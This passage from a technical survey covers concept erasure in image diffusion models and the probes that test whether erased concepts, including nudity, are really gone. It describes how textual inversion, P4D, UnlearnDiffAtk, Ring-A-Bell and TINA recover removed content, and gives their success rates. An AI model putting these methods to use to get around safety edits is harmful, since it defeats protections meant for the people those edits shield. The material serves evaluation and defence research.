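The edit leaves part of the erased concept in place and alters both neighbours, because two numbers cannot satisfy three conflicting conditions. Weight matrices in real models have hundreds of numbers in each row, so a few edits conflict much less. The conflict grows when the list is long or the concepts are similar.

The second bracket in the formula must also have an inverse, and it has none if the listed vectors do not span the whole space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes an extra term in the objective that guarantees an inverse. TIME, an earlier method that UCE generalises, used such a term, λ‖W − W₀‖², which penalises any change to the matrix.

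Suppose the developer in the small example lists nothing to preserve and relies on this term, with λ = 0.1. The resulting W = (0.09, 1) erases (1, 0) more completely and doesn't change the output for (0, 1), but it lowers the output for (0.6, 0.8) from 1.4 to 0.85. A general penalty on change therefore does little to protect a concept that resembles the erased one.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

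The UCE paper compares the method with ESD-u on ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls. Gandikota and colleagues erased one object at a time, generated 500 pictures per object, and used an image classifier to check for the object named in the prompt. They used NudeNet to detect nudity in pictures generated from the I2P prompts. The last row of the table gives the LPIPS between the original and edited models' pictures for the same ordinary captions. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, so a lower value means less change.

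| Measure | Unedited | UCE | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased object recognised | 78.2% | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| Other nine objects recognised | 78.2% | 79.8% | 63.2% |
| Reduction in nudity | – | 49% | 64% |
| Change to ordinary pictures (LPIPS) | – | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The results vary widely between objects, which the averages don't show. After ESD-u was used to remove churches, the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures, compared with 8.4% after UCE. For garbage trucks, ESD-u did slightly better (10.4% against 14.8%). The unedited model produced a recognisable cassette player only 15.6% of the time, so a low rate for that object after editing is weak evidence of erasure.

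UCE removed less nudity than ESD-u, probably because it edits only the cross-attention matrices and many I2P prompts never mention nudity. ESD-x, which also changes only cross-attention, gave results close to UCE's.

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found in tests on objects that UCE erased the most but preserved other objects worst, while ESD preserved the quality of other objects but often still drew the ones it was meant to erase. The UCE paper may have reached a different conclusion about preservation partly because it used the ESD variant that does more damage to other concepts.

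UCE can also erase many concepts at once. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and marked the rest to be preserved. With 100 artists erased, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.32 to 30.08 and the FID rose from 14.49 to 15.09. With 500 erased, the CLIP score was 21.06 and the FID 72.40, so the model had lost much of its general ability. The researchers suggest that a model must retain a critical mass of artists to generate pictures well.

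### Other methods

Concept ablation trains the denoiser to treat the unwanted concept as a broader one, called the anchor. Kim and Qi write the general form of such methods as

min ‖e_θ(x, c_erase) − e(x, c_anchor)‖²

where e is the original denoiser and e_θ the edited one. A named painter might become simply "artist". If the anchor's prediction in the running example is 0.4, guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.7, which is what the original model would produce for the anchor. The edited model should therefore draw an ordinary picture of the broader concept, whereas ESD leaves the outcome open. But *All but One* notes that the change also affects concepts close to the erased one.

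MACE erases many concepts in two stages. It first trains a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, to erase each concept, then merges the adapters into the model with a closed-form calculation similar to UCE's. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE can erase up to 100 concepts together, but training an adapter for each requires a lot of computation.

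Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the denoiser's loss on the unwanted concept, which makes the model less likely to generate it. Because this loss is a squared error with no upper limit, there is no natural point at which to stop, and too much training can ruin the model for other subjects.

A task vector avoids raising the loss directly. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce the unwanted concept more often, then moves the original weights the opposite way:

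θ_new = θ − a · (θ_tuned − θ)

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, a strength of a = 2 gives 0.50 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.44. The method assumes that reversing the weight changes that teach a concept makes the model forget it, which is plausible for small changes but less certain for large ones. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) tests task vectors and gradient ascent alongside ESD and UCE.

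Some methods try to find the parts of the network responsible for a concept. SalUn, as Kim and Qi describe it, updates only the weights that influence the concept most. Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite the denoiser's internal activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_nd_n

Each d is a fixed direction, and most of the strengths f are zero for any one picture. If a feature is active mainly when the model draws a certain object, a program can subtract that feature and leave the others alone. This works well only if the concept has features of its own. Subtracting features during generation is a form of steering, since it leaves the weights unchanged.

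Developers can edit the text encoder instead of the denoiser. Kim and Qi consider this more portable, because any generator that uses the same encoder can adopt the edited version. The advantage is smaller for recent generators that combine CLIP with T5, since the concept can still reach the denoiser through T5.

### Why flow-matching models need different methods

*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3, whose sampler follows a different noise schedule. That is too strong, because the target itself carries over. In rectified flow, the noise follows from the velocity v:

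e = z_t + (1 − t) · v

Substituting this into ESD's target gives the same rule for velocities:

v_target = v_u − h · (v_c − v_u)

where v_u is the prediction without the prompt and v_c the prediction with it.

The network's design is the larger difficulty, because UCE edits matrices that receive a fixed text vector for each concept, whereas the text vectors in the transformer of Esser and colleagues change from layer to layer. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) lists further differences in FLUX, another flow-matching generator, including its additional T5 encoder and how it represents the positions of words and image patches.

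Guidance may also matter. The tests in that paper ran FLUX.1 Schnell, a few-step model, at a guidance scale of 1, so the sampler used the model's prediction for the prompt without changing it. ESD's target of −0.1 then stays at −0.1 instead of becoming −2.05, so generation does not amplify the removal.

### Erasure by reward

The method FlowErase-RL replaces the target prediction with a score for the finished picture. As in the second stage of SafeGuard-VL's training, the model produces several results for each prompt, and those with above-average rewards become more likely. If r_i is the reward of picture i, its advantage over the group is

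A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The procedure never has to specify the correct velocity at each step, and it does not depend on a particular kind of attention layer.

For nudity, the reward is

r = n − 2s + CLIP(picture, harmless prompt)

where n and s are a detector's scores for "neutral" and "sensitive", and the harmless prompt is the original request without the nudity. A picture with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and a CLIP similarity of 0.3 earns 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0. With scores of 0.2 and 0.8, it would earn −1.1. For objects and styles, only the CLIP term remains.

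A second reward protects other subjects. It favours pictures that match unrelated prompts and stay close to reference pictures for those prompts. The program switches between the two rewards, spending more time on preservation when erasure is going well. The second reward was also necessary for erasure. When the experimenters tried to erase gas pumps without it, 88.8% of the original recognition rate remained, compared with 0% when they included it.

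Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FlowErase-OPD*, extended the method to several concepts at once. They used FlowErase-RL to make 12 models, each with one concept erased: nudity, Van Gogh's style or one of ten objects. They then trained a single LoRA adapter to imitate all 12, a process called distillation. The student model generates a picture by its own steps, and at each step the loss compares its next latent with the one that the relevant teacher would produce:

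L = Σ ½ ‖μ_student − μ_teacher‖²

The original model serves as an extra teacher for ordinary captions. A controller gives more training to the concepts with the highest loss and reduces the share of ordinary captions when any concept lags too far behind.

Both papers use FLUX.1 Schnell to compare their methods with ESD, EraseAnything and DVE. EraseAnything trains adapters for flow-matching transformers, while DVE corrects the velocity during generation without changing the weights. The table shows how much of each concept remained after erasure, as a percentage of the unedited model's figure. For nudity, that figure is the number of exposed body parts NudeNet found in pictures generated from the I2P prompts, and for objects it is the classifier's recognition rate.

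| Method | Concepts erased | Nudity remaining | Erased objects remaining | Other objects remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | One at a time | 69.6% | 54.8% | 55.4% |
| EraseAnything | One at a time | 59.8% | 79.0% | 71.7% |
| DVE | One at a time | 33.4% | 3.8% | 19.4% |
| FlowErase-RL | One at a time | 8.8% | 0.8% | 98.1% |
| ESD | Several together | 80.0% | 84.9% | – |
| FlowErase-RL | Several together | 27.9% | 5.5% | – |
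| FlowErase-OPD, 1,000 epochs | Several together | 11.0% | 5.2% | – |
| FlowErase-OPD, 4,000 epochs | Several together | 12.8% | 0.6% | – |

On this model, ESD damaged other objects as much as the one it was meant to erase. DVE removed the target objects but also most of the others. Only FlowErase-RL erased the target objects and preserved the others, and its advantage is too large to be explained by small differences in measurement.

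The nudity figures include armpits, bellies and feet, which account for 389 of the 602 body parts detected in the unedited model's pictures. Without those and male chests, FlowErase-RL reduced the count from 207 to 28, which leaves about 14% of the detections instead of the 8.8% left when every body part is counted.

On FLUX, FlowErase-RL also raised the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 31.33 to 32.57. The paper presents this as an improvement in the model, but CLIP similarity was part of the reward, so the score favours this method. The same training did not preserve general performance on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it reduced detected body parts from 743 to 29 but also lowered the CLIP score from 33.11 to 28.35 and raised the FID from 34.86 to 56.38.

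Both methods also did well on prompts from attack programs designed to bring nudity back. Across six collections of such prompts, FlowErase-RL left between 2.5% and 14.8% of the unedited model's count, and FlowErase-OPD left between 0.9% and 12.0%.

FlowErase-RL preserves the model's other abilities less well when it erases more concepts together. With five objects erased, the recognition rate for the other objects fell to 71.3% of its original value. With all ten erased, the FID was 75.07, compared with 43.55 for the unedited model and 42.05 for FlowErase-OPD.

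Sun and colleagues report rates of 11.0% for nudity and 0.6% for objects together in their main results, but their comparison of training lengths shows that the two rates come from different models. Longer training improved the removal of objects and slightly worsened the removal of nudity. The model had erased all ten objects in the test, so they report no recognition rate for objects that should have stayed. The FID shows that ordinary pictures remained intact, but not whether the model can still draw things that closely resemble an erased object.

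A distilled model also depends on its teachers. When Sun and colleagues used ESD models as teachers in a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the student left 356 of 621 detected body parts and its ESD teacher left 357.

### Removing concepts one after another

The methods above assume that the developer knows every concept to remove in advance. But artists and others may ask for removals at different times, so each edit starts from a model that earlier edits have changed. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by erasing 100 celebrities one by one from Stable Diffusion 1.4, replacing each with "person". It then used a vision-language model to identify the people in pictures of the erased celebrities and of 100 others.

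In the table, SPEED is a closed-form method that restricts each edit to directions that hardly affect a chosen set of protected concepts, and CEASE is Wu and colleagues' own method. They measured FID against the unedited model's images.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | CLIP score, ordinary captions | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 | 0 |
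| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 21.96 | 61.5 |
| UCE | 0% | 0% | 13.15 | 241.4 |
| Concept ablation | 0% | 0% | 24.26 | 50.7 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 | 46.2 |

UCE's perfect erasure score is meaningless here because the model could no longer draw anyone recognisably. In the earlier test, UCE erased 100 artists at once with little damage, but when Wu and colleagues erased 100 artistic styles one after another, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 26.52 to 13.97. The tests also differ in the number of protected artists, so erasing the styles one at a time may not explain the whole difference.

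The damage accumulates because each edit slightly changes the outputs for concepts that nobody listed for protection. Wu and colleagues show that an edit for a single token has the form

Δ_i = α_i β_iᵀ

For any text vector c, the edit adds β_iᵀc times the direction α_i to the output. After N edits, the squared size of the total change is

Σ_i Σ_j (β_iᵀc) · (α_iᵀα_j) · (β_jᵀc)

This sum has N terms for single edits and N² − N terms for pairs of different edits. Suppose each of 100 edits moves an unrelated output by 0.01. The total movement is 1 if all the movements have the same direction, but √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 if they are perpendicular to one another, because the pair terms are then zero.

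Using "person" as the shared replacement makes this worse, because an edit that alters the output for "person" also affects the output for every celebrity whom earlier edits mapped to it. Some prompts naming these celebrities then produced noise instead of a generic portrait.

CEASE adds two constraints to SPEED. It requires each edit Δ_i to satisfy Δ_i c* = 0, where c* is the vector for the replacement concept "person", so no edit can change it. When it detects interference, it also removes the main output directions of earlier edits from the new one. The FID on ordinary captions fell from 107.2 to 48.6 with the first constraint alone, to 59.7 with the second alone, and to 46.2 with both.

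The mathematics explains only part of the damage. By the end of the sequence, UCE's measured interference on ordinary captions was slightly lower than CEASE's, but UCE's pictures were far worse, so the size of the change in these outputs is not a reliable measure of picture quality.

CEASE also erased objects and characters less thoroughly than SPEED. After 100 erasures, a classifier still recognised 11.8% of the erased ones, compared with 5.7% for SPEED, but CEASE preserved more of the others (71.0% against 66.2%). Wu and colleagues tested sequences only on Stable Diffusion models and left FLUX to future work. FlowErase-OPD learns all its concepts together, so its results do not show how it would handle requests arriving one at a time.

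## Testing whether a removed concept is really gone

The simplest test of concept erasure is to ask for the concept by name and look at the picture, but a picture without the concept doesn't prove that the model can no longer draw it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that generators draw a coherent picture even when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. So if a model with churches erased draws an empty field for "a photo of a church", it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may only have stopped drawing them for the word "church".

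Methods such as ESD and UCE remove a concept by changing how the model responds to the concept's name. Testing the model with the same name therefore checks only the response that the developer changed. A probe searches for other inputs that still make the model draw the concept.

### Learning a new word for the concept

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested erased models with a probe they call Concept Inversion. It uses textual inversion, a technique for adding a subject of the user's choice to a generator without changing its weights. The program adds a placeholder word to the vocabulary and learns a vector for it from a few example pictures. The search minimises

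E ‖ e − e_θ(z_t, t, v) ‖²

where v is the new vector and z_t comes from an example picture. This is the ordinary training loss, but the weights θ stay fixed and only v changes.

A tester needs the model's weights and at most a few dozen pictures of the concept. Pham and colleagues did not allow changes to the weights, because fine-tuning on enough pictures would trivially restore the concept.

The seven methods tested include ESD, UCE and concept ablation. Forget-Me-Not trains the model to give the concept's words little cross-attention. Selective Amnesia trains it to draw substitute pictures for the concept, and penalises changes to weights that matter for other subjects. The other two, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, are steering methods.

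The table shows how often a classifier recognised ten erased objects and how often a celebrity detector recognised two erased people. "By name" means the prompt included the name of the object or person, and "inverted" means the prompt used the learned word in place of the name.

| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, inverted | People, by name | People, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 77.9% | – | 90.9% | – |
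| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Concept ablation | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |

The attack raised average recognition of erased objects across the seven methods from 9.89% to 57.94%. For erased people, the paper gives a rise from 8.15% to 67.13%, although the results in its table average 65.6% after the attack. For artistic styles, 50 people compared each picture with real works by the same artist and rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that the style matched. The average rating was 1.31 when the prompt named the artist and 3.7 when it used the learned word.

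The averages include negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. The main result holds without them, since recognition of erased objects rose from 3.5% to 50.0% for the five methods that do change the weights.

Pham and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that all seven erasure methods can be "fully circumvented". When they used Concept Inversion to recover concepts erased by Forget-Me-Not, the recovery rate was 93.4% for parachutes but zero for churches and English springer spaniels. With Selective Amnesia, it was 87.0% for French horns but only 2.0% for chain saws. They note that some of the models that resisted Concept Inversion also produced poor images for unrelated prompts.

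Ordinary textual inversion failed against steering with a negative prompt, so the experimenters had to include the steering formula in the search. Safe Latent Diffusion was the hardest method to get around, especially at its Max setting.

Pham and colleagues suspect that erasure works much like a filter on the input. On this view, the model still contains the concept but connects it to a different place in the space of text vectors. Their evidence is that words learned in models with Van Gogh's style erased also produced the style when used in the original model.

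### Searching for text instead of a vector

A learned vector corresponds to no real word, so only someone who runs the model can use it. Users of an online service can send only text, and three groups wrote programs that search for text. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, introduced P4D. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, introduced UnlearnDiffAtk. Ring-A-Bell comes from Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*

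| Probe | What the tester needs | Quantity the search lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Inversion | Erased model's weights and example pictures | Error in predicting the noise added to the examples |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Erased model's weights and a target picture | Error in predicting the noise added to the target |
| P4D | Weights of the erased and the original model | Difference between the two models' noise predictions |
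| Ring-A-Bell | A text encoder | Distance between the prompt's embedding and one shifted towards the concept |

P4D starts with a picture that the original model generates from a prompt P containing the concept. It mixes noise into the picture's latent and looks for a new text P* that minimises

‖ e_original(z_t, P) − e_erased(z_t, P*) ‖²

If the two predictions agree, both models remove the same noise and should end up with similar pictures.

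Chin and colleagues tested P4D on ESD models with cars or French horns erased. They kept only prompts for which the original model drew the object and the ESD model did not. They counted a prompt as a success if any of three pictures showed the object. Two versions of P4D together recovered cars for 56.6% of prompts and French horns for 72.7%.

Inserting randomly chosen words into the prompt brought back cars for 22.7% of prompts and French horns for 18.9%, so a good part of ESD's weakness here can be found without optimisation. The French horn result comes from a single prompt with 200 different seeds, so it gives little evidence of how well the search would work with other wording.

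UnlearnDiffAtk doesn't need the original model. It treats the erased denoiser as a classifier, on the principle that a prompt describes a picture well if it helps the denoiser predict the noise in that picture. Let E(c) be the average squared error with prompt c. If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that prompt c′ is the right description of picture x is

p(c′ | x) = 1 / Σ_j exp(E(c′) − E(c_j))

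where the sum runs over all candidate prompts, including c′ itself. With two candidates whose errors are 1.0 and 2.0, the first has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. Lowering its error to 0.5 raises the probability to 0.82. The other candidates stay the same throughout the search, so the program only has to lower E(c′). That is the loss used in textual inversion, except that UnlearnDiffAtk looks for a few real tokens to add to a prompt instead of a new vector.

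The target picture does not have to come from the original model. When the experimenters took target pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 1.4, the rate for churches erased with ESD stayed at 60%.

The next table gives attack success rates from the *UnlearnDiffAtk* experiments. The object rows are averages over churches, parachutes, tench (a fish) and garbage trucks. An attack on Van Gogh's style counted as successful only if a classifier ranked that style first among 129 styles.

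| Erased model | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, ESD | 5.5% | 38% | 43.5% |
| Objects, Forget-Me-Not | 45% | 98% | 98.5% |
| Van Gogh's style, ESD | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Van Gogh's style, Forget-Me-Not | 10% | 54% | 56% |
| Van Gogh's style, concept ablation | 12% | 68% | 77% |
| Van Gogh's style, UCE | 62% | 98% | 94% |

UnlearnDiffAtk did about as well as P4D in roughly a quarter less time. The attack success rates include prompts that produced the concept without any attack, and two of the models had many such prompts. UCE still produced Van Gogh's style for 62% of the unaltered prompts, so the attack accounts for only about a third of the successes. Forget-Me-Not produced erased objects for 45% of unaltered prompts, compared with 3.9% of pictures in Pham and colleagues' test. Forget-Me-Not's developers had published training code only for erasing people,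 so Pham and colleagues had to choose their own settings for objects. Such choices can change the outcome a great deal.

Ring-A-Bell needs no access to the erased model. Hsu and colleagues write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept and average the differences between their embeddings:

ĉ = (1/N) Σ [ f(prompt with the concept) − f(prompt without it) ]

Here f is the text encoder and N is the number of pairs. Averaging cancels out whatever is peculiar to each pair. For example, if one pair differs by (2, 0.5) and another by (2, −0.5), the average is (2, 0). The program adds a multiple of ĉ to an ordinary prompt's embedding, then searches for text whose embedding is as close as possible to the result. Zhuang and colleagues used a similar embedding direction to make an object disappear from a scene.

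In Hsu and colleagues' tests on violent and sexual content, Ring-A-Bell raised the attack success rate for every removal method, in most cases by about 30 percentage points or more. But the rate for the unedited model rose by a similar amount, so some of the gain probably comes from prompts that request the content more forcefully rather than from a weakness in the erasure. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for Van Gogh's style, Ring-A-Bell succeeded against ESD on only 6% of prompts, compared with 30% for P4D and 32% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts without running the erased model, so it cannot adapt to what the erasure changed.

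A low success rate can also mean that the search was poor. Chin and colleagues tried a version of P4D that optimises vectors directly, without turning them into real tokens. It recovered French horns for 25.0% of prompts, while the comparable text version reached 62.6%. Every text is also a sequence of vectors, so the vector search could have found the better solutions but didn't. Steering during the search can hide weaknesses in the same way. When Chin and colleagues switched it off for the search and on again for the test, P4D's success rate rose in all six comparisons.

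### Seven methods under several probes

Lu and colleagues applied different kinds of probe to the same erased models, so the probes' results can be compared. They erased ten objects and three artistic styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol) from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, using seven methods: UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u, gradient ascent, task vectors, RECE and STEREO. RECE and STEREO also search for inputs that bring the concept back, and remove those too.

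Two of the probes, textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk, optimise the model's input. The others give the model part of a picture or change how it generates one.

In the inpainting probe, the erased model receives a picture of the concept with a square cut out of the middle and has to fill the gap. In the completion probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finishes the picture from a latent that is still mostly noise.

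The noise probe puts extra random noise into the latent after every denoising step:

z_(t−1) = (z_t − α · e_θ) + η · e

The first part is the normal removal of noise, e is fresh noise, and η sets its strength. An erased model may only lead the sampler away from the concept, in which case the added noise might bring the concept back. The program generates 24 pictures per prompt at different values of η and keeps the one with the highest CLIP score for the concept.

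This table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the same rate for concepts that should have remained. The table leaves out styles, which Lu and colleagues scored with CLIP.

| Method | By name | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Added noise | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
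| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

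When prompts name the erased concept, all seven methods look successful, with the concept appearing 0% to 4.4% of the time. With textual inversion, the rate rises to 71.2% for UCE, almost as high as its rate for concepts that were not erased, but only to 6.3% for STEREO.

The methods that resist best also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. STEREO and gradient ascent each leave a recognition rate of about 52% for these concepts, compared with 75.0% for UCE, so part of their resistance could come from general damage to the model. Dividing the recognition rate under textual inversion by the rate for unrelated concepts adjusts for this. The ratio is 95% for UCE and 12% for STEREO, so damage explains only a small part of the gap in resistance between them.

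Some of the measurements are less informative than they look, because keeping the best of 24 pictures raises the rate even if the added noise does nothing. ESD-u drew the erased object in 1.0% of ordinary pictures. If each of 24 pictures had an independent 1% chance of showing the object, at least one would show it about 21% of the time, which is not far below the 27.7% in the table. The paper also argues mathematically that added noise makes the probability of recovery greater than zero, but this is a weak claim because random noise can in principle lead to almost any picture.

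The table omits the classifier's results for inpainting, which were between 61.7% and 69.1% for the erased models and 77.7% for the original. The square covers only about a fifth of the picture, and the classifier's input included the rest unchanged, so a high rate would be likely whatever the model put in the gap. CLIP scores for the filled area alone are more useful, ranging from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the original model.

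Lu and colleagues also trained ESD for 200 updates, whereas Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000. Longer training might have made the ESD models harder to probe.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues explain these differences by distinguishing two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but the prompt no longer makes it do so. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input, and the prompt instead produces a similar subject that is still probable.

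ESD's starting formula, P(x) / P(c | x)^h, makes pictures of the concept less probable under any prompt, which would be destruction. But its training changes the denoiser's prediction for one prompt, which is closer to avoidance. The choice of layers also matters. Textual inversion recovered the object 65.9% of the time from ESD-x, which trains only cross-attention, and 31.8% of the time from ESD-u.

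If the destruction account is right, the model should settle on one neighbouring subject as erasure gets stronger, because the prompt still leads to the same region. Under avoidance, its pictures should become as varied as those it generates without a prompt. Lu and colleagues generated 25 pictures per concept at different strengths of erasure and tracked their CLIP embeddings. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one alternative, while ESD gave more varied results. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent alternative. Such consistency would be expected of UCE and concept ablation whenever the developer chooses a specific replacement.

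Most of the table fits the distinction. Nearly every probe easily recovers the removed concept from models edited with UCE or either version of ESD. After gradient ascent, the concept is hard to recover with any probe, though slightly less so with UnlearnDiffAtk. The remaining methods fit less well.

RECE appears to destroy the concept when tested with UnlearnDiffAtk, which succeeds 7.2% of the time, but only to avoid it when tested with textual inversion, which succeeds 58.2% of the time. UnlearnDiffAtk searches over tokens, so it has far fewer inputs to choose from. RECE may have blocked the inputs that can be expressed in words but left most of the others able to produce the concept.

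Against STEREO, textual inversion succeeds 6.3% of the time and added noise 1.1%. But in the completion test, where the erased model takes over from the original after 10 steps, STEREO still draws the object in 21.2% of images. Task vectors do worse than STEREO under UnlearnDiffAtk and added noise, but draw the object in only 6.1% of images in the completion test. The tests rank the two methods differently, which suggests that a single quantity can't capture how thoroughly a concept has been destroyed.

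Inpainting also gives conflicting results. Areas filled in after erasure with ESD-u, which Lu and colleagues class as avoidance, have a lower CLIP score for the concept than those filled in after gradient ascent (23.9 against 24.8). Scores vary by two to three points between runs, so the difference could be chance, but it does not confirm the classification. After erasure with task vectors, the model resisted textual inversion but could still fill in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

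Results also vary from case to case. Lu and colleagues show examples in which added noise brought back a church from models that had resisted both textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk. They call the distinction between avoidance and destruction "not absolute" and recommend testing with several probes. The two are probably best seen as ends of a range, and a method can be near one end when probed with text and near the other when probed with half-finished images.

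The distinction also doesn't settle how much should be removed along with the concept. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model with Van Gogh's style erased should still be able to paint like Edvard Munch. Destruction tends to affect such related concepts more. The study's 13 concepts include no actions, relationships or abstract ideas such as violence, for which it is even less clear how much should be removed.

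### Whether the probe supplies the concept itself

A successful probe does not prove that the concept was still in the model. Textual inversion was designed to teach a generator subjects it has never seen, such as a particular person's pet, so a vector learned from pictures of parachutes might teach an erased model to draw parachutes again. In the completion probe, the original model may already have drawn the outline of a church before the erased model begins.

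The results suggest that learned vectors carry information from the examples. In the human study by Pham and colleagues, pictures made with Concept Inversion matched the artists' styles better than pictures from the unerased model. For chain saws, the classifier's rate was 86.6% when Concept Inversion was used to attack Safe Latent Diffusion, and 68.6% when the original model was given the object's name. The learned word apparently describes typical examples of the concept better than the concept's name does.

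Pham and colleagues ran two controls. One compared film characters that appear often in Stable Diffusion's training data with characters that appear rarely or not at all. Textual inversion worked well for Sonic and Miles Morales, and much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. For the other, they trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving the zeros out of one model's data. Textual inversion produced worse zeros with that model.

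Both controls suggest that the vector cannot supply everything, but the paper presents them only as sample pictures, without a success rate, so they don't show how much it can supply. A character who resembles many others in the data is also easier to assemble from known parts than one who resembles none. A parachute could likewise be assembled from parts such as fabric, ropes and sky.

Lu and colleagues used the same kind of probe on all seven erased models. Textual inversion recovered the objects in 0.6% of pictures after gradient ascent, against 71.2% after UCE. If the learned vector carried the whole concept, it should have worked on both models. The same reasoning applies to half-made pictures, which led to the object in 3.2% of cases after gradient ascent and 62.1% after UCE. Gradient ascent also damaged the model's ability to draw other things, which complicates the comparison. But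 the model still drew unrelated concepts recognisably about half the time, so damage alone is unlikely to explain rates this low.

In tests with sexual content, Chin and colleagues learned vectors in the original model and then used them in an ESD model, where the vectors succeeded for only 11.9% of prompts. Vectors learned in the erased model itself did much better in Pham and colleagues' tests. The gap supports the idea that erasure moves the concept to a different input, although the two studies differ in their prompts, judges and number of examples.

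In Du and colleagues' experiment, the early steps fixed the outline of a fish, but the model filled it in as a feather, following the later prompt. An erased model that completes a half-made picture of a church from its outline is therefore probably supplying some of the details itself.

A better control would apply the same probe to a model that never learned the concept. If a is the success rate on the erased model, b the rate on the original and n the rate on a model trained without the concept, then the share of the concept that remains is roughly

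(a − n) / (b − n)

Suppose a probe recovers an object in 60% of pictures from the erased model and 78% from the original. If it also succeeds in 20% of pictures from a model trained without the object, subtracting that 20% from both figures gives a share of 40/58, or 69%. If it succeeds in 55% instead, the share is 5/23, or 22%, and most of the apparent recovery comes from the probe.

Training a large generator from scratch for each concept would take a lot of compute, but a researcher could estimate n with less. One way is to use small models, as in the test with digits, but report success rates. Another is to probe the original model for subjects that first appeared after its training data were collected. For textual inversion, the researcher could also check the recovered pictures for details that none of the examples contained, such as the back of an object shown only from the front.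 For the completion probe, a model without the concept would need the same half-made pictures.

### Recovery without any text

The optimised inputs described so far all go through the text. *TINA* (2026) describes a probe that leaves the prompt empty and searches for a starting noise instead. Given a picture of the erased concept, it looks for noise that the edited model will turn back into that picture, using a sampler that adds no randomness. Running the sampler backwards does not find such noise, so the probe uses optimisation. *TINA+* (2026) is a later version that looks for paths from noise to picture that are consistent with the model's normal denoising.

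The probe can find erased content that a search through text cannot. Xiang and colleagues, largely the same group that developed the probe, compared it with others on models with Van Gogh's style erased. In the table, AdvUnlearn trains the model against adversarial prompts, and VisualErase is the group's own defence.

| Model | By name | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | TINA+ |
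|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 76% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| ESD | 2% | 6% | 30% | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| Concept ablation | 12% | 14% | 68% | 77% | 14% | 72% |
| RECE | 18% | 20% | 62% | 64% | 40% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

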